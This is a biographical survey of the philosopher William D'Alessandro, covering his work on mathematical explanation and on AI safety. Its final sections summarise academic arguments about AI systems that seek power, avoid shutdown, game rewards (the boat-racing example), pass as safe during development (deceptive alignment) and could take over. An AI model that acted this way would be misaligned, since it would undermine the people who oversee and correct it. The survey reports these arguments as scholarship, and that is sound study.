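# William D'Alessandro: career and work on mathematical explanation and AI safety

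## Education, academic posts and the move into AI safety

William (Bill) D'Alessandro is an assistant professor of philosophy at William & Mary in Williamsburg, Virginia. He became known for his work on explanation in mathematics. Since 2023 he has also published on AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI systems from causing harm, above all large-scale harm. Much of the debate in that field concerns existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. His William & Mary profile, *William D'Alessandro*, divides his research into two strands, one on explanation, understanding, models and proofs, and the other on how increasingly powerful AI systems affect people's lives and institutions. The second strand is much newer. No paper, talk or course that he lists from before 2023 has AI in its title, though he spent a week on it in a course he taught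 in 2022.

### Training and early posts

D'Alessandro grew up in Niagara County, New York, and received a BA in philosophy from Canisius College in nearby Buffalo in 2006. He received his PhD in philosophy from the University of Illinois Chicago in 2017 and lectured there from 2018 to 2020. In 2019 he added a master's degree in mathematics from the same university. By then he had already published a paper on what mathematicians gain in explanation by reducing arithmetic to set theory.

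In Chicago he taught undergraduates logic, ethics, metaphysics and theory of knowledge, and he taught critical thinking to public health students. In a 2016 article he argued against the common view that some things are true in a story without the text stating them. He also did moral philosophy as a sideline, well before he wrote about the ethics of AI. In 2018 he gave a talk on whether it is wrong to prefer attractive romantic partners, which became a journal article in 2023.

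In 2020 he moved to the Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy at Ludwig Maximilian University (LMU) as a postdoctoral fellow. He held that post until 2023 and remains an external member of the center. For part of that time he also taught logic and critical thinking to first-year business students at the Frankfurt School of Finance and Management. His first two master's seminars in Munich, one on metaphysics and the sciences and the other on the philosophy of mathematical practice, were closely related to his research.

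### Longtermism in Munich, 2022

D'Alessandro's third seminar, "Longtermism: Ethics and the Future", taught in the summer term of 2022, was a departure from the earlier two. In the syllabus, *Longtermism*, D'Alessandro (2022) defined longtermism as the view that how the distant future goes matters morally, and that people now have a pressing responsibility to see that it goes well. Students were to ask whether this view is compelling and to consider several hard problems along the way: whether one can harm someone by creating them, how to compare populations of different sizes, whether to discount future benefits, and how far anyone can predict the effects of acting now.

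Week five covered AI. The required reading was two chapters from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, one on whether doom is the default outcome of building machines smarter than humans and the other on how to control such machines. The recommended readings included Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* and a more skeptical paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon. Some of the recommended pieces appear to date from after the teaching ended, so the posted list is probably a later revision. In week eight the class read "The paralysis argument", in which Andreas Mogensen and Will MacAskill argue that a morality much stricter about causing harm than about giving benefits forbids almost everything a person might do.

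Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker that funds work on AI risk among other causes, recommended $19,000 for developing the course, under a call for courses on topics relevant to its grantmaking. It lists the seminar among its examples for new applicants. EA Funds, a funding body within effective altruism, the movement that tries to use evidence and argument to do as much good as possible, paid for a series of accompanying talks. Five philosophers were on the program, including Mogensen and Richard Pettigrew of Bristol, whose talk was on whether longtermism should recommend hastening human extinction.

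Funders sympathetic to longtermism thus paid for much of this, but the reading list is evidence that the course was not advocacy. The last week paired Phil Torres's "The case against longtermism", a fierce attack, with a piece by the blogger Scott Alexander.

The Torres essay caused a small dispute that autumn, when EA Munich, the city's effective altruism group, advertised a nine-week online course based on the seminar. D'Alessandro was the instructor and one of the organizers. A commenter called the essay dishonest and said that assigning it did a disservice to longtermism and to its critics. The organizers partly agreed, calling it "annoying" and to some extent unfair. They kept it because it was probably the best-known attack on longtermism, it gathered many objections in one place, and they thought it healthy to hear from people who reject the whole program. They said they would prefer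 a less flawed piece that did the same job but did not know of one.

In December D'Alessandro spoke on "Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and Altruistic Longtermism" at the Global Priorities Institute's *11th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research*, a two-day meeting in Oxford with longtermism as one of its two themes. Deontological theories hold that duties and permissions do not depend mainly on how good an act's consequences are.

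D'Alessandro seems to have turned toward AI before the Center for AI Safety, where he went next, announced its philosophy fellowship on September 7, 2022. His Munich seminar, which had finished by the end of July, already included Bostrom on AI and the argument about harm and benefit that runs through his first AI paper. The Oxford talk shows little on its own, because it came three months after the announcement. As for his motive, he writes on his public profile only that on the ethics side he is "particularly interested in the transformative effects and potential risks of future AI systems".

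### The philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a San Francisco nonprofit that does research and tries to build up the field. Dan Hendrycks, who holds a doctorate in machine learning from Berkeley, founded it. CAIS argued in its *About Us* that philosophers could help because AI safety is a young field with "nebulous, imprecise, and ill-defined" concepts, which philosophers are good at clarifying. It wanted them to consider whether and how advanced AI could pose an existential risk, what processes might shape the behavior of such systems, and how to build systems more likely to behave ethically as the world changes.

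Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks (2022), in *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety*, invited doctoral students and postdocs to apply for a full-time fellowship from January to August 2023. It offered a $60,000 grant, student fees and a housing stipend. Professors eventually took part as well. The organizers told one inquirer that fellows would have to pursue unrelated research in their free time. D'Alessandro was still formally a postdoc in Munich, but for those eight months he could, in principle, work on mathematics only in his free time.

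Open Philanthropy recommended $1,433,000 to CAIS in connection with the fellowship. Good Ventures dates the award to February 2023, a month after the program began, in *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes*. The full sum overstates the fellowship's cost because it also supported a workshop on adversarial robustness (how well AI systems hold up against inputs designed to make them fail) and prizes for safety competitions at NeurIPS 2022, a large machine learning conference.

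The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* lists thirteen guest speakers. Nine worked in philosophy or ethics, including Peter Railton, Hilary Greaves, Shelly Kagan, L.A. Paul and Vincent Müller, whose paper D'Alessandro had recommended to his Munich students. The other four were AI researchers: Victoria Krakovna and Rohin Shah of DeepMind, Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley and David Krueger of Cambridge.

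Halfway through the fellowship, the fellows posted drafts online for comment in a collection called *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables*. D'Alessandro's contribution had started as one long paper, which he split in two. In one half he asked whether an AI aligned with deontological morality would be safe, and in the other he discussed the relation between two goals for advanced AI. The first goal was that it behave morally, with decisions governed by well-chosen ethical norms, and the second was that it behave safely, so that its decisions do not "unduly harm or endanger humans". His project was to distinguish these goals, which people often treat as nearly the same. He invited criticism, noting that the deontology literature is large and that many of the draft's ideas could be developed further. When the deontology paper reached print in 2025, he said that it would not exist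 without what he had learned from four colleagues at CAIS, Mitchell Barrington, Simon Goldstein, Nick Laskowski and Nathaniel Sharadin.

By autumn 2023, CAIS counted eighteen original papers from the fellows, many of them still drafts. Their subjects included interpretability (working out what goes on inside an AI model), corrigibility (designing systems that people can correct or shut down) and scenarios in which several powerful AI systems compete. The fellows had also obtained $50,000 for a workshop to bring technical and conceptual researchers together, and had arranged a special issue of the journal *Philosophical Studies* on AI safety. Its editors were Hendrycks, whose organization ran the fellowship, and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who according to Rutgers University had held a fellowship at CAIS that year. Because both editors had ties to CAIS, the special issue is weaker evidence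 of interest from the rest of philosophy than one with outside editors would be.

The fellows disputed premises of the standard argument for AI risk rather than simply restating it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini published "Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe". Elliott Thornley's first draft, "There are No Coherence Theorems", challenged a family of results that people in AI safety had often invoked to argue that advanced agents will act as if maximizing some quantity. J. Dmitri Gallow's "Instrumental Convergence?" questioned the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. Philosophers who had come only to lend their credentials to the argument would probably not have chosen these topics.

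Before the program started, the organizers said that a repeat would depend on how the first round went. For its three-month *AI and Society Fellowship* (2026), the Center for AI Safety turned instead to scholars of economics, law, international relations and neighboring disciplines.

### Biological risk and AI stand-ins for people

D'Alessandro's months at CAIS led to two short co-authored papers, apart from the work on deontology. Both are about language models of the kind that already existed in 2023, not the large questions about runaway AI.

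The first, "Large Language Models and Biorisk", appeared in the *American Journal of Bioethics*. D'Alessandro and his co-authors worried that assistants such as ChatGPT could make it easier for malicious people to cause harm with dangerous biological agents, and that AI-assisted misinformation could make the harm worse. They proposed a set of policies in response. The first one listed in the abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers and their work, is that subject-matter experts should evaluate biomedical AI systems before release. Using experts is sensible because a software developer may not recognize a dangerous answer, but the proposal leaves open questions such as who appoints the experts and whether a bad result would block a release.

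The second paper, "AI language models cannot replace human research participants", appeared in *AI & Society*. D'Alessandro wrote it with Jacqueline Harding, Nicholas Laskowski and Robert Long. They were replying to Dillion and colleagues, a group of psychologists who had suggested that language models might take the place of human subjects in some research on moral judgment. Harding and her co-authors argued that people are indispensable to such research in several ways.

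Moral psychology studies how people make moral judgments, and the only way to find out whether a model's answers match people's is to ask people. A model that has matched them on old questions may fail on a new one, and researchers most want to study new questions. A psychologist could still use a model to, say, try out the wording of a questionnaire before giving it to human subjects.

D'Alessandro has since returned to the subject at greater length in "AI Surrogacy in Psychological Research", a chapter for a Routledge volume on AI in science. A surrogate here is an AI system that does some part of the research humans have traditionally done. The chapter starts from a more favorable view of AI than the earlier paper. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, AI tools hold "considerable promise" for psychology, and models have reproduced a variety of complex human cognitive behaviors with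 impressive success. The two starting points are compatible, since one can deny that models could ever replace human participants and still want to know which jobs in a psychology study they could do well.

A 2025 commentary discusses "digital doppelgängers", AI systems that developers train to imitate one particular person, usually for use after that person's death. It disputes earlier writers' assumption that one general-purpose copy per person would be enough. It cites performance and also information security, because a copy that knows everything its original knew could reveal private information to strangers.

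### Oxford and William & Mary

After CAIS, D'Alessandro went to the University of Oxford as a Marie Skłodowska-Curie/UKRI Postdoctoral Fellow and also held a research fellowship at Wolfson College. Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships are a European Union scheme for researchers who want new skills through training and through moves between countries, disciplines or sectors, and they last one or two years, according to the University of Oxford's *Marie Skłodowska-Curie Postdoctoral Fellowships*. The title includes "UKRI" because UK Research and Innovation, the British public research funder, took over the funding of fellows at British host institutions after the United Kingdom failed to sign an agreement with the European Commission in time. A philosopher with one of these awards told the blog Leiter Reports (2023) that British universities could not take part without that agreement.

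In Oxford he continued the work he had begun in San Francisco. According to MINT's *William D'Alessandro*, a short biography from that period, he was working on aligning AI with deontological morality, on why human control of humanity's future matters, and on two survey articles about AI risk and AI safety. Both surveys have since appeared in *Philosophy Compass*, in 2024 and 2025.

He lists the Oxford fellowship as running from 2023 to 2025 and his current post, an assistant professorship at William & Mary, as starting in 2024, so the two overlap. In May 2026, William & Mary also listed him as an associate editor of *Inquiry*, a general philosophy journal. He edits the sections on number theory and on nondeductive methods in mathematics for the online index PhilPapers. The Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory (MINT) research group names him as a research affiliate, but its entry still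 places him at Oxford, so the affiliation may have lapsed.

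## Work on explanation and understanding in mathematics

Explanatory proofs show why a theorem is true, while other proofs show only that it is true. Most of D'Alessandro's work in the philosophy of mathematics is about what distinguishes the two.

For example, the formula n(n + 1)/2 for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n can be proved by induction, which means checking the first case and then showing that each case leads to the next. For n = 1 the formula gives 1. If it is right for n, then adding n + 1 gives n(n + 1)/2 + (n + 1), which simplifies to (n + 1)(n + 2)/2, the same formula for the next number. This proof is valid, but it doesn't show where the formula comes from. Another way to prove it is to write the sum forward and then backward underneath. Each of the n columns adds up to n + 1, so the two rows together make n(n + 1), and one row is half of that. Many people feel that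 this second proof explains the formula.

A theory of mathematical explanation is hard to build because philosophers disagree about which proofs explain anything. In science, philosophers with rival accounts of explanation agree on many of the examples. D'Alessandro works in the philosophy of mathematical practice, which takes its evidence from what working mathematicians do and say, and he relies heavily on their remarks about what explains what.

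### Explanation without proofs

The recent debate goes back to a 1978 paper by the philosopher Mark Steiner, who treated explaining a mathematical fact as finding the right proof of it. In *Mathematical Explanation Beyond Explanatory Proof*, D'Alessandro called this assumption "proof chauvinism", the view that explanatory proofs are essential to all or most mathematical explanations, and argued that it is false. The paper began as part of his Chicago dissertation, and the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* later made it an Editor's Choice.

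D'Alessandro's main evidence is that mathematicians often say that something other than a proof does the explaining, such as a theorem, a diagram or a whole theory. One popular book states, without proof, that a whole number is a sum of two squares only if every prime that leaves remainder 3 on division by 4 appears an even number of times in its prime factorization. The book's author then remarks that this explains why 12 is not such a sum (12 is 2 × 2 × 3, and the 3 appears once). A chauvinist could suppose that the author had an unstated proof in mind. D'Alessandro replies that one would then expect the author to point to whatever makes the proof illuminating, and that nobody does so in cases like this.

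His longest example is Galois theory. The quadratic formula gives the solutions of any equation of degree two using only arithmetic and roots. Mathematicians found similar formulas for degrees three and four in the sixteenth century, and in 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved that there is none for degree five. Évariste Galois then settled the general question. He associated each equation with a group, a collection of ways to permute its solutions, and showed that a formula exists exactly when that group is "solvable". A group is solvable if a chain of subgroups leads from the trivial group up to the whole group, with each subgroup normal in the next and each quotient commutative. Roughly, one can take the group apart in stages, and in each of the resulting pieces the order of operations makes no difference. For the general equation of degree n, the group contains every permutation of n things.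 That group is solvable for n up to 4 and not for n of 5 or more, which is why the formulas run out. (Some individual equations of degree five, such as x⁵ = 2, still have solutions of the required kind.)

D'Alessandro thinks that the explanation in this case comes from theorems, namely Galois's criterion and the results about which permutation groups are solvable. Philosophers had usually assumed that it comes from a proof. Mathematicians who discuss the case cite these theorems or the theory in general, and he found none who cited the proof. Galois's own proofs were also obscure and full of gaps. If the explanation had to be a proof, then either Galois explained very little or someone else supplied the explanation later, at a date that would be hard to specify.

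The philosopher Marc Lange has an answer to some of this. He accepts that a theorem can explain its instances, but only if it has a proof that treats them all alike, so the explanatory power comes from the proof. D'Alessandro responds by citing unproved conjectures. The four-color theorem states that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that no neighboring regions match. It is a special case of Hadwiger's conjecture about networks, which nobody had proved when he was writing. The graph theorist Paul Seymour nonetheless suggested that the conjecture, if true, might supply the "real" reason for the four-color theorem. This reply is good but not decisive, because mathematicians who talk this way may be assuming that someone will find a suitable proof. D'Alessandro sees no reason to think they would change their minds if nobody did, but he is guessing how they would react.

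A referee for the journal suggested that theorems may explain specific facts, such as the one about 12, while explaining a general theorem usually requires a good proof. This compromise seems harder to dismiss. D'Alessandro grants that something like it may be right but doubts that anyone can separate specific facts from general ones. For example, it is a general fact about circles that they cross a given line at most twice, and this is also a very special case of a theorem about polynomials. But a distinction can be useful even if it is relative. Asking why 12 is not a sum of two squares is different from asking why the two-squares theorem holds, and a proof seems much more important for answering the second question.

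### Numbers as dots

D'Alessandro's *Viewing-as Explanations and Ontic Dependence* offers mathematical counterexamples to the popular view that all explanations involve dependence, meaning that whatever does the explaining must cause, make up or otherwise determine the thing explained. The paper won the American Philosophical Association's 2019 Routledge, Taylor & Francis Prize, which goes to the two best papers by philosophers in limited-term jobs.

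The sum of the first n odd numbers is always n². Induction proves this without showing much about why it is true. The numbers can also be represented as dots. One dot is a square of side 1. Adding three dots in an L along two sides makes a square of side 2, and adding five more makes a square of side 3. Enlarging a square of side n − 1 to side n takes 2n − 1 dots, which is the nth odd number. A fact about arrangements of dots thus seems to explain a fact about numbers, even though numbers are not made of dots and dots do not cause them to be as they are.

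A defender of dependence can reply that the dots only illustrate some fact about the numbers themselves, and that this fact is the explanation. D'Alessandro does not see how one could give the same explanation without the arrays. But he admits in a footnote that stars or triangles would work as well as dots, since only the arrangement matters. This helps his opponents more than he allows. If any countable things will do, the explanation may rest on facts about counting, and it is not odd for arithmetic to depend on those. His cases from higher mathematics are stronger. For instance, geometers can view the hyperbolic plane as half of a sphere whose radius is an imaginary number, and this explains why its trigonometry looks so much like that of an ordinary sphere.

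Lange agrees with D'Alessandro on this question. In a reply to a 2025 critique by Maarefi, he denies that explanatory proofs work by giving information about a theorem's grounds, the facts that make it true.

D'Alessandro is more cautious about science. Some philosophers think Niels Bohr's model of the atom explains the light that hydrogen gives off, even though the electron orbits it describes do not exist. But scientists usually want explanations that help them intervene and control things, and a fiction of this kind may not do that. Mathematicians cannot intervene on numbers, so they do not have this reason to reject explanations that rely on fictions. He ends the paper by suggesting that an explanation might simply be something that leaves people better off cognitively, for instance by making a fact more obvious or less surprising.

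### Quadratic reciprocity

That suggestion raises the problem that different people may be better off with different explanations. D'Alessandro's *Proving Quadratic Reciprocity* studies a theorem that mathematicians disagree about in this way.

A number is a square modulo p if some perfect square leaves the same remainder when divided by p. If p and q are different odd primes and at least one of them leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, then p is a square modulo q exactly when q is a square modulo p. If both leave remainder 3, then exactly one is a square modulo the other.

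The first rule applies to the primes 3 and 5, because 5 leaves remainder 1 on division by 4. Perfect squares leave remainder 0, 1 or 4 on division by 5, so 3 is not a square modulo 5. They leave remainder 0 or 1 on division by 3, while 5 leaves 2, so 5 is not a square modulo 3. The answers match, as they should. The second rule applies to 3 and 7. Here 7 is a square modulo 3, because it leaves remainder 1, but 3 is not a square modulo 7, because squares leave remainder 0, 1, 2 or 4 on division by 7.

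Number theorists find this very surprising. The Chinese remainder theorem implies that a number's remainder on division by one prime is independent of its remainder on division by another, so one would expect the two questions about squares to be unrelated too. Carl Friedrich Gauss found the first proof in 1796, at age 19, and later found seven more. By 2019 there were 246 known proofs.

D'Alessandro compares three proofs of quadratic reciprocity. Almost nobody likes Gauss's first, an induction that rules out eight kinds of counterexample one after another. The second, due to Gauss and Gotthold Eisenstein, counts the whole-number grid points inside a rectangle p/2 wide and q/2 high, with one corner at the origin and a diagonal drawn from that corner. If the number of points below the diagonal is even, q is a square modulo p; if it is odd, q is not. The number of points above the diagonal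 determines in the same way whether p is a square modulo q. The rectangle contains (p − 1)/2 × (q − 1)/2 points, which is an odd number only when both primes leave remainder 3 on division by 4, so the two answers differ only in that case. For 3 and 5 there are two points, one on each side, so both answers are no. For 3 and 7 there are three, two below and one above, so one answer is yes and the other no.

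The third proof, which David Hilbert published in the 1890s, uses algebraic number theory. Hilbert enlarged the rational numbers by adding a pth root of 1. The enlarged system contains a smaller one that includes the square root of either p or −p. In the smaller system, the prime q either splits into two factors or remains prime. It splits exactly when p (or −p) is a square modulo q, and also exactly when q is a square modulo p, so the two conditions are equivalent.

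Some mathematicians call the counting proof "remarkably direct and insightful", but the number theorist Fernando Gouvêa says that it gives "no insight at all", and others who share his view hold that only algebraic number theory explains the theorem. D'Alessandro thinks the two groups value different things. The counting proof is transparent, meaning that it presents a clear and easily grasped reason. Hilbert's proof is deep because it derives the theorem from remote, more fundamental ideas and shows how it fits with other results. One proof could in principle be both, but deep proofs tend to need a lot of machinery, which makes them hard to grasp. D'Alessandro resists the idea that depth is the better quality. Gauss complained that his own early proofs either drew on sources "much too remote" or were too laborious, and he wanted something simple and natural.

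This account of the disagreement is plausible, but it does not quite fit what the critics say. Gouvêa denies that the counting proof explains the theorem at all, rather than saying that he prefers another kind of explanation. If both proofs explain, as D'Alessandro holds, then Gouvêa is partly mistaken and does not just have different tastes. D'Alessandro also suggests that mathematical subcultures account for some of the split, but this is shaky, as he acknowledges, because one of the counting proof's warmest admirers is an algebraic number theorist.

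Other philosophers have also written about how to compare proofs. Wilhelm, in *Comparing Mathematical Explanations*, proposes a theory of when one proof is at least as explanatory as another. If transparency and depth pull against each other, some pairs of proofs may have no overall ranking. Wagner (2026), in *This proof which is not one*, raises the prior difficulty that what counts as one proof depends on context. For example, Gauss's version of the counting proof of reciprocity was pure arithmetic, and Eisenstein added the geometry that makes it so easy to follow. Whether these are two proofs or one proof written in two ways affects what one says about its transparency.

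### Explanation as understanding

D'Alessandro developed his most general theory with Ellen Lehet, an independent philosopher. In *A Noetic Account of Explanation in Mathematics*, they hold that a piece of mathematics is explanatory if and only if it produces the right kind of understanding. On this account, theorems and diagrams can be explanatory as well as proofs, and explanation does not require dependence. The hard part is to say which kind of understanding is right.

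Matthew Inglis and Juan Pablo Mejía Ramos had already given an answer from cognitive psychology. They think that understanding something means having a well-organized schema of it in long-term memory. A schema is a structured mental representation that helps a person remember and reason about a subject. On their account, a good proof builds or improves such schemas.

D'Alessandro and Lehet object that a person can have the explanation without much of a schema. If you type the three digits of any row, column or main diagonal on a calculator's number pad, then type them again in reverse, as in 123321, the result is always divisible by 37. This is because the three digits are evenly spaced, so they have the form a, a + d, a + 2d. The six-digit number is therefore 1221 × (91a + 10d), and 1221 is 3 × 11 × 37. This completely explains a trivial fact but teaches the reader almost nothing else about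 such numbers. A person can also have a rich schema without the explanation. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-color theorem by computer in 1976, they drew on a century of well-organized knowledge, but mathematicians still complain that they do not know why the theorem is true.

D'Alessandro and Lehet replace schemas with what they call explanatory objectives. A person who wants an explanation usually wants something in particular, such as a link to another field, an intuitive grasp of the result, an account of what depends on what, or the removal of a surprise. A proof explains if it achieves such an objective. People choose their objectives, but whether a proof achieves one is a matter of fact, and people can be wrong about it. No single feature makes an objective explanatory, but explanatory objectives resemble one another in overlapping ways, like members of a family.

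The best data on the question challenge this view. Mejía Ramos and colleagues (2021), who say they are not proof chauvinists in D'Alessandro's sense, asked 38 mathematicians to compare nine proofs of one simple fact about a cubic polynomial, and collected 760 judgments. The mathematicians agreed strongly about which proofs explained more, with a reliability coefficient of 0.947, where 1 would be perfect. If explanation depends on people's aims, and aims vary, one might expect more disagreement. D'Alessandro and Lehet suggest that people with no special stake in a fact fall back on general virtues like transparency. That may be so, but they offered this hypothesis after seeing the results, and one easy theorem isn't enough to confirm it.

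Two of the nine proofs contained essentially the same algebra, one in ordinary prose and the other as a clumsy two-column list. The prose version was rated highest of the nine, and the list much lower. If explaining only meant tracking what depends on what, the two should have done equally well. But the mathematicians may have been partly rating how pleasant each proof was to read.

The theory may also be circular. On D'Alessandro and Lehet's view, to explain is to meet an explanatory objective, and an objective is explanatory because it resembles other explanatory objectives. They can point to clear cases, but the theory gives little guidance on unclear ones.

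### Better evidence about practice

Much of this work relies on quotations that D'Alessandro selected himself. The paper on proof chauvinism begins its argument with seven of them. Seven good examples are enough to show that some mathematical explanations do not involve explanatory proofs, but not that most do not, because the examples do not measure how common such explanations are.

He has since turned to problems of method. In "Toward a Methodology for the Philosophy of Mathematical Practice" (*Philosophy of Science*, 2025), he argues that the field has never settled what it means to take practice seriously, and that this has begun to slow progress on its central problems. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, he proposes five canons to remedy this. A forthcoming chapter, "Using Large Language Models to Study Mathematical Practice", concerns corpus analysis, in which researchers search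 large bodies of mathematical writing rather than rely on a few case studies. Language models suit this work because a search for the word "explains" will miss a mathematician who calls a lemma "the real reason" for something, and will return many passages that only explain notation.

### Language models as philosophers

D'Alessandro has also asked how good large language models are at philosophy. His chapter "LLMs as Philosophers: What Can They Do? Why Aren't They Better?" came out in May 2026 in *Understanding Science with Large Language Models?*, edited by Grasshoff, Simons and colleagues. In the abstract on PhilPeople, he says current models discuss philosophical ideas and evaluate arguments at a high level but are "conspicuously bad" at producing interesting original philosophy. He rejects the explanations that models cannot invent new concepts and that they cannot really reason, and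 instead blames the way developers train them to reason. Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. This works best in fields like mathematics, where a program can often check whether an answer is right, but nobody has a comparable check for whether a philosophical idea is good.

AI's results in mathematics later in 2026 fit the mathematical half of this diagnosis. Retraction Watch reported in its October 2026 article *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* that OpenAI posted the manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, on October 6, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems, and withdrew three the next day over a sign error. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, wrote in its November 2026 post *...and the proof is checked in Lean* that about 45 percent of the papers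 came with proofs that a computer can check.

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the primes are distributed, was proved with AI assistance in November 2026. D'Alessandro had given a talk in January 2022 about what might justify believing the hypothesis before it was proved. He and Lehet also used it as an example while it was still open. They say that a number theorist who wants a geometric understanding of why the hypothesis is true would not get it from a perfectly good proof of another kind.

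The philosophical half of the diagnosis is harder to check. Ye, Moore and colleagues interviewed 21 professional philosophers, who did not find language models useful for critical thinking, but those interviews were about earlier models. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* describes ways to proceed without verifiable answers. In one, philosophers choose the AI systems that are best at philosophy, and those systems judge the next generation. In another, from the researcher Carl Shulman, developers build several systems that form beliefs in different ways, then put the philosophical questions to whichever does best on questions with verifiable answers. This works only if skill at checkable questions carries over to uncheckable ones. If D'Alessandro is right about current models, it has not carried over very well so far.

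## Arguments for catastrophic AI risk and the value of human control

D'Alessandro wrote his two surveys of AI risk and AI safety with Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, a philosopher at Rutgers University–Newark who was a CAIS fellow in the same year as D'Alessandro. Adam Bales, a philosopher then at Oxford who has written on whether advanced AI systems would behave like ideally rational agents, also co-wrote the first.

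In "Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk" (2024), Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini review two influential arguments. They define catastrophe as globally devastating harm or a threat to human existence, autonomy or potential. They concentrate on AI systems that do harm in pursuit of their own goals and leave out malicious misuse, which D'Alessandro had covered in his paper on biological risk. They ask readers to take the arguments "as aiming at plausibility rather than very high probability or proof". Opinions on the risk differ widely. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks extinction is the default outcome of advanced AI, Joe Carlsmith put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at more than 10 percent, and David Thorstad questions whether it is anywhere near that high.

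### The Problem of Power-Seeking

AI systems have already caused deaths, for example when self-driving cars hit pedestrians, but causing a global catastrophe would take much more power. The argument from power-seeking is that some AI systems will seek such power and may get it, that the result could be catastrophic, and that people may build and deploy these systems anyway.

The reason to expect AI systems to seek power is the Instrumental Convergence Thesis, the claim that certain subgoals, such as gaining resources, improving oneself and avoiding shutdown, are useful for a wide variety of final goals. Even a system whose only goal is to prove theorems could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers. A system with the goal of doing nothing is one exception, since it has little use for money.

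J. Dmitri Gallow examined the proposed subgoals and concluded that some are plausibly convergent and others are not. Peter Salib made a related case against self-improvement, arguing that an AI system has a reason not to create an improved successor if it cannot control that successor's goals. Bales and colleagues point out that Gallow's negative results treat a system's desires as a random draw from all possible desires, whereas human intentions and training methods will constrain what real systems want. This is also a problem for believers in the thesis, because subgoals that help with most possible goals may not help with the goals that real systems end up with. Both sides should therefore be arguing about which goals those are likely to be.

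These arguments assume that AI systems will have goals. Carlsmith expects developers to build goals in or get them as a by-product of training, because systems with goals are good at complicated tasks. Eric Drexler replies that developers can and should build advanced AI without goals of this kind. He may be right that they can, but developers now routinely turn language models into agents that carry out long tasks by themselves.

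Another argument for expecting goals appeals to coherence. Suppose a system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a little for each swap. A trader can take its money by cycling it through these swaps indefinitely. Nobody can do this to an agent that maximizes expected utility, which roughly means scoring every outcome and picking the option with the best average score. Some people conclude that advanced AI systems will be such agents. Bales and Elliott Thornley have each disputed this. A system could also avoid exploitation by, for example, remembering what it has already paid and refusing to trade, so being unexploitable doesn't show that it maximizes anything.

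Bales and colleagues think an AI system that seeks power might get it if it is far better than people at useful things like persuasion, weapons research or playing the stock market. AI systems may also be very numerous, since software is easy to copy, and people may hand over power, as an army would by letting AI run its drones. None of this requires AI to be conscious or have humanlike desires. But large numbers help AI systems only if they cooperate. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales notes that this depends partly on whether people have anything to offer AI systems as allies, and whether AI systems find it easier to cooperate with one another than with people.

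Powerful AI systems would be dangerous if they competed with people for resources or tried to stop people from interfering with them. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon doubt that very capable systems would do this. They challenge Nick Bostrom's Orthogonality Thesis, the claim that almost any final goal can be combined with any level of intelligence. They accept that the thesis may be true if intelligence means skill at finding means to ends, as Bostrom intends. But they think that a system could threaten humanity only if it had a richer kind of intelligence, including the ability to reflect on its own goals, and that such a system would seek rational and ethical coherence.

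Bales and colleagues answer that some historical figures threatened large parts of humanity without ever examining themselves in this way. This is a good answer because even if those people reasoned badly, as Müller and Cannon could say, a system that reasoned equally badly would still be dangerous.

Steven Pinker and others have objected that the people who design AI systems can make them safe, and that companies have every reason to do so because a catastrophe would be bad for business. Bales and colleagues find this reasonable in principle. In practice, they say, competition between companies and governments may leave too little time for safety, and developers may not foresee the danger.

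They give two examples from systems that learned by trial and error. In a boat-racing game, developers rewarded a system for collecting points, and it learned to steer in circles picking up points instead of winning the race. That reward was wrong, but a system can also learn the wrong behavior from a correct reward. Shah and colleagues trained a system to collect virtual apples and avoid monsters, and it learned to pick up shields, which it kept doing even where there were no monsters.

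These examples show that designers often fail to predict what a system will learn, though both faults were easy to spot afterward. A system that appears safe during development and becomes dangerous only in use is more worrying. People in the field call this deceptive alignment. Researchers have outlined how a developer might argue that its safeguards are good enough to deploy a powerful model whose goals may be bad. But as of October 2026, nobody had demonstrated such an argument, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. This is a serious gap because Pinker's objection works only if companies can tell safe systems from unsafe ones.

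Bales and colleagues do not assign probabilities to these steps. Even if each of the four is fairly plausible, the whole argument may not be. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be about 41 percent. That would still be alarmingly high for a catastrophe, but much lower estimates are also defensible.

### The Singularity Hypothesis

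According to the Singularity Hypothesis, once AI systems can contribute to AI research, each improvement will help bring about the next, and progress will become very rapid. Such rapid progress could produce systems capable enough to seize power. It could also result from power-seeking, if a system improved itself to serve its goals.

David Chalmers gave the best-known philosophical version of the argument in 2010. He argued that, unless something prevents it, people will create human-level AI, which will soon lead to AI that surpasses most humans, and soon after that to AI far beyond human level.

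Chalmers argues that if evolution could produce human intelligence, nothing in principle stops people from producing human-level AI. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith have argued that machines with general intelligence are impossible, but Bales thinks nobody understands general intelligence well enough to be confident about this.

Going beyond human-level AI requires a method that people can extend. Some ways of making human-level AI might not be extendible, but Chalmers replies that the resulting AI could help find a better method.

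The last step depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. To see why the size of these increases matters, suppose one generation of AI takes two years to build, the next takes one year, the next half a year, and so on. The total, 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, never exceeds four years, however many generations there are. If every generation takes two years, ten of them take twenty years and development doesn't speed up. If the first takes two years and each later one takes twice as long as the one before, five take 62 years.

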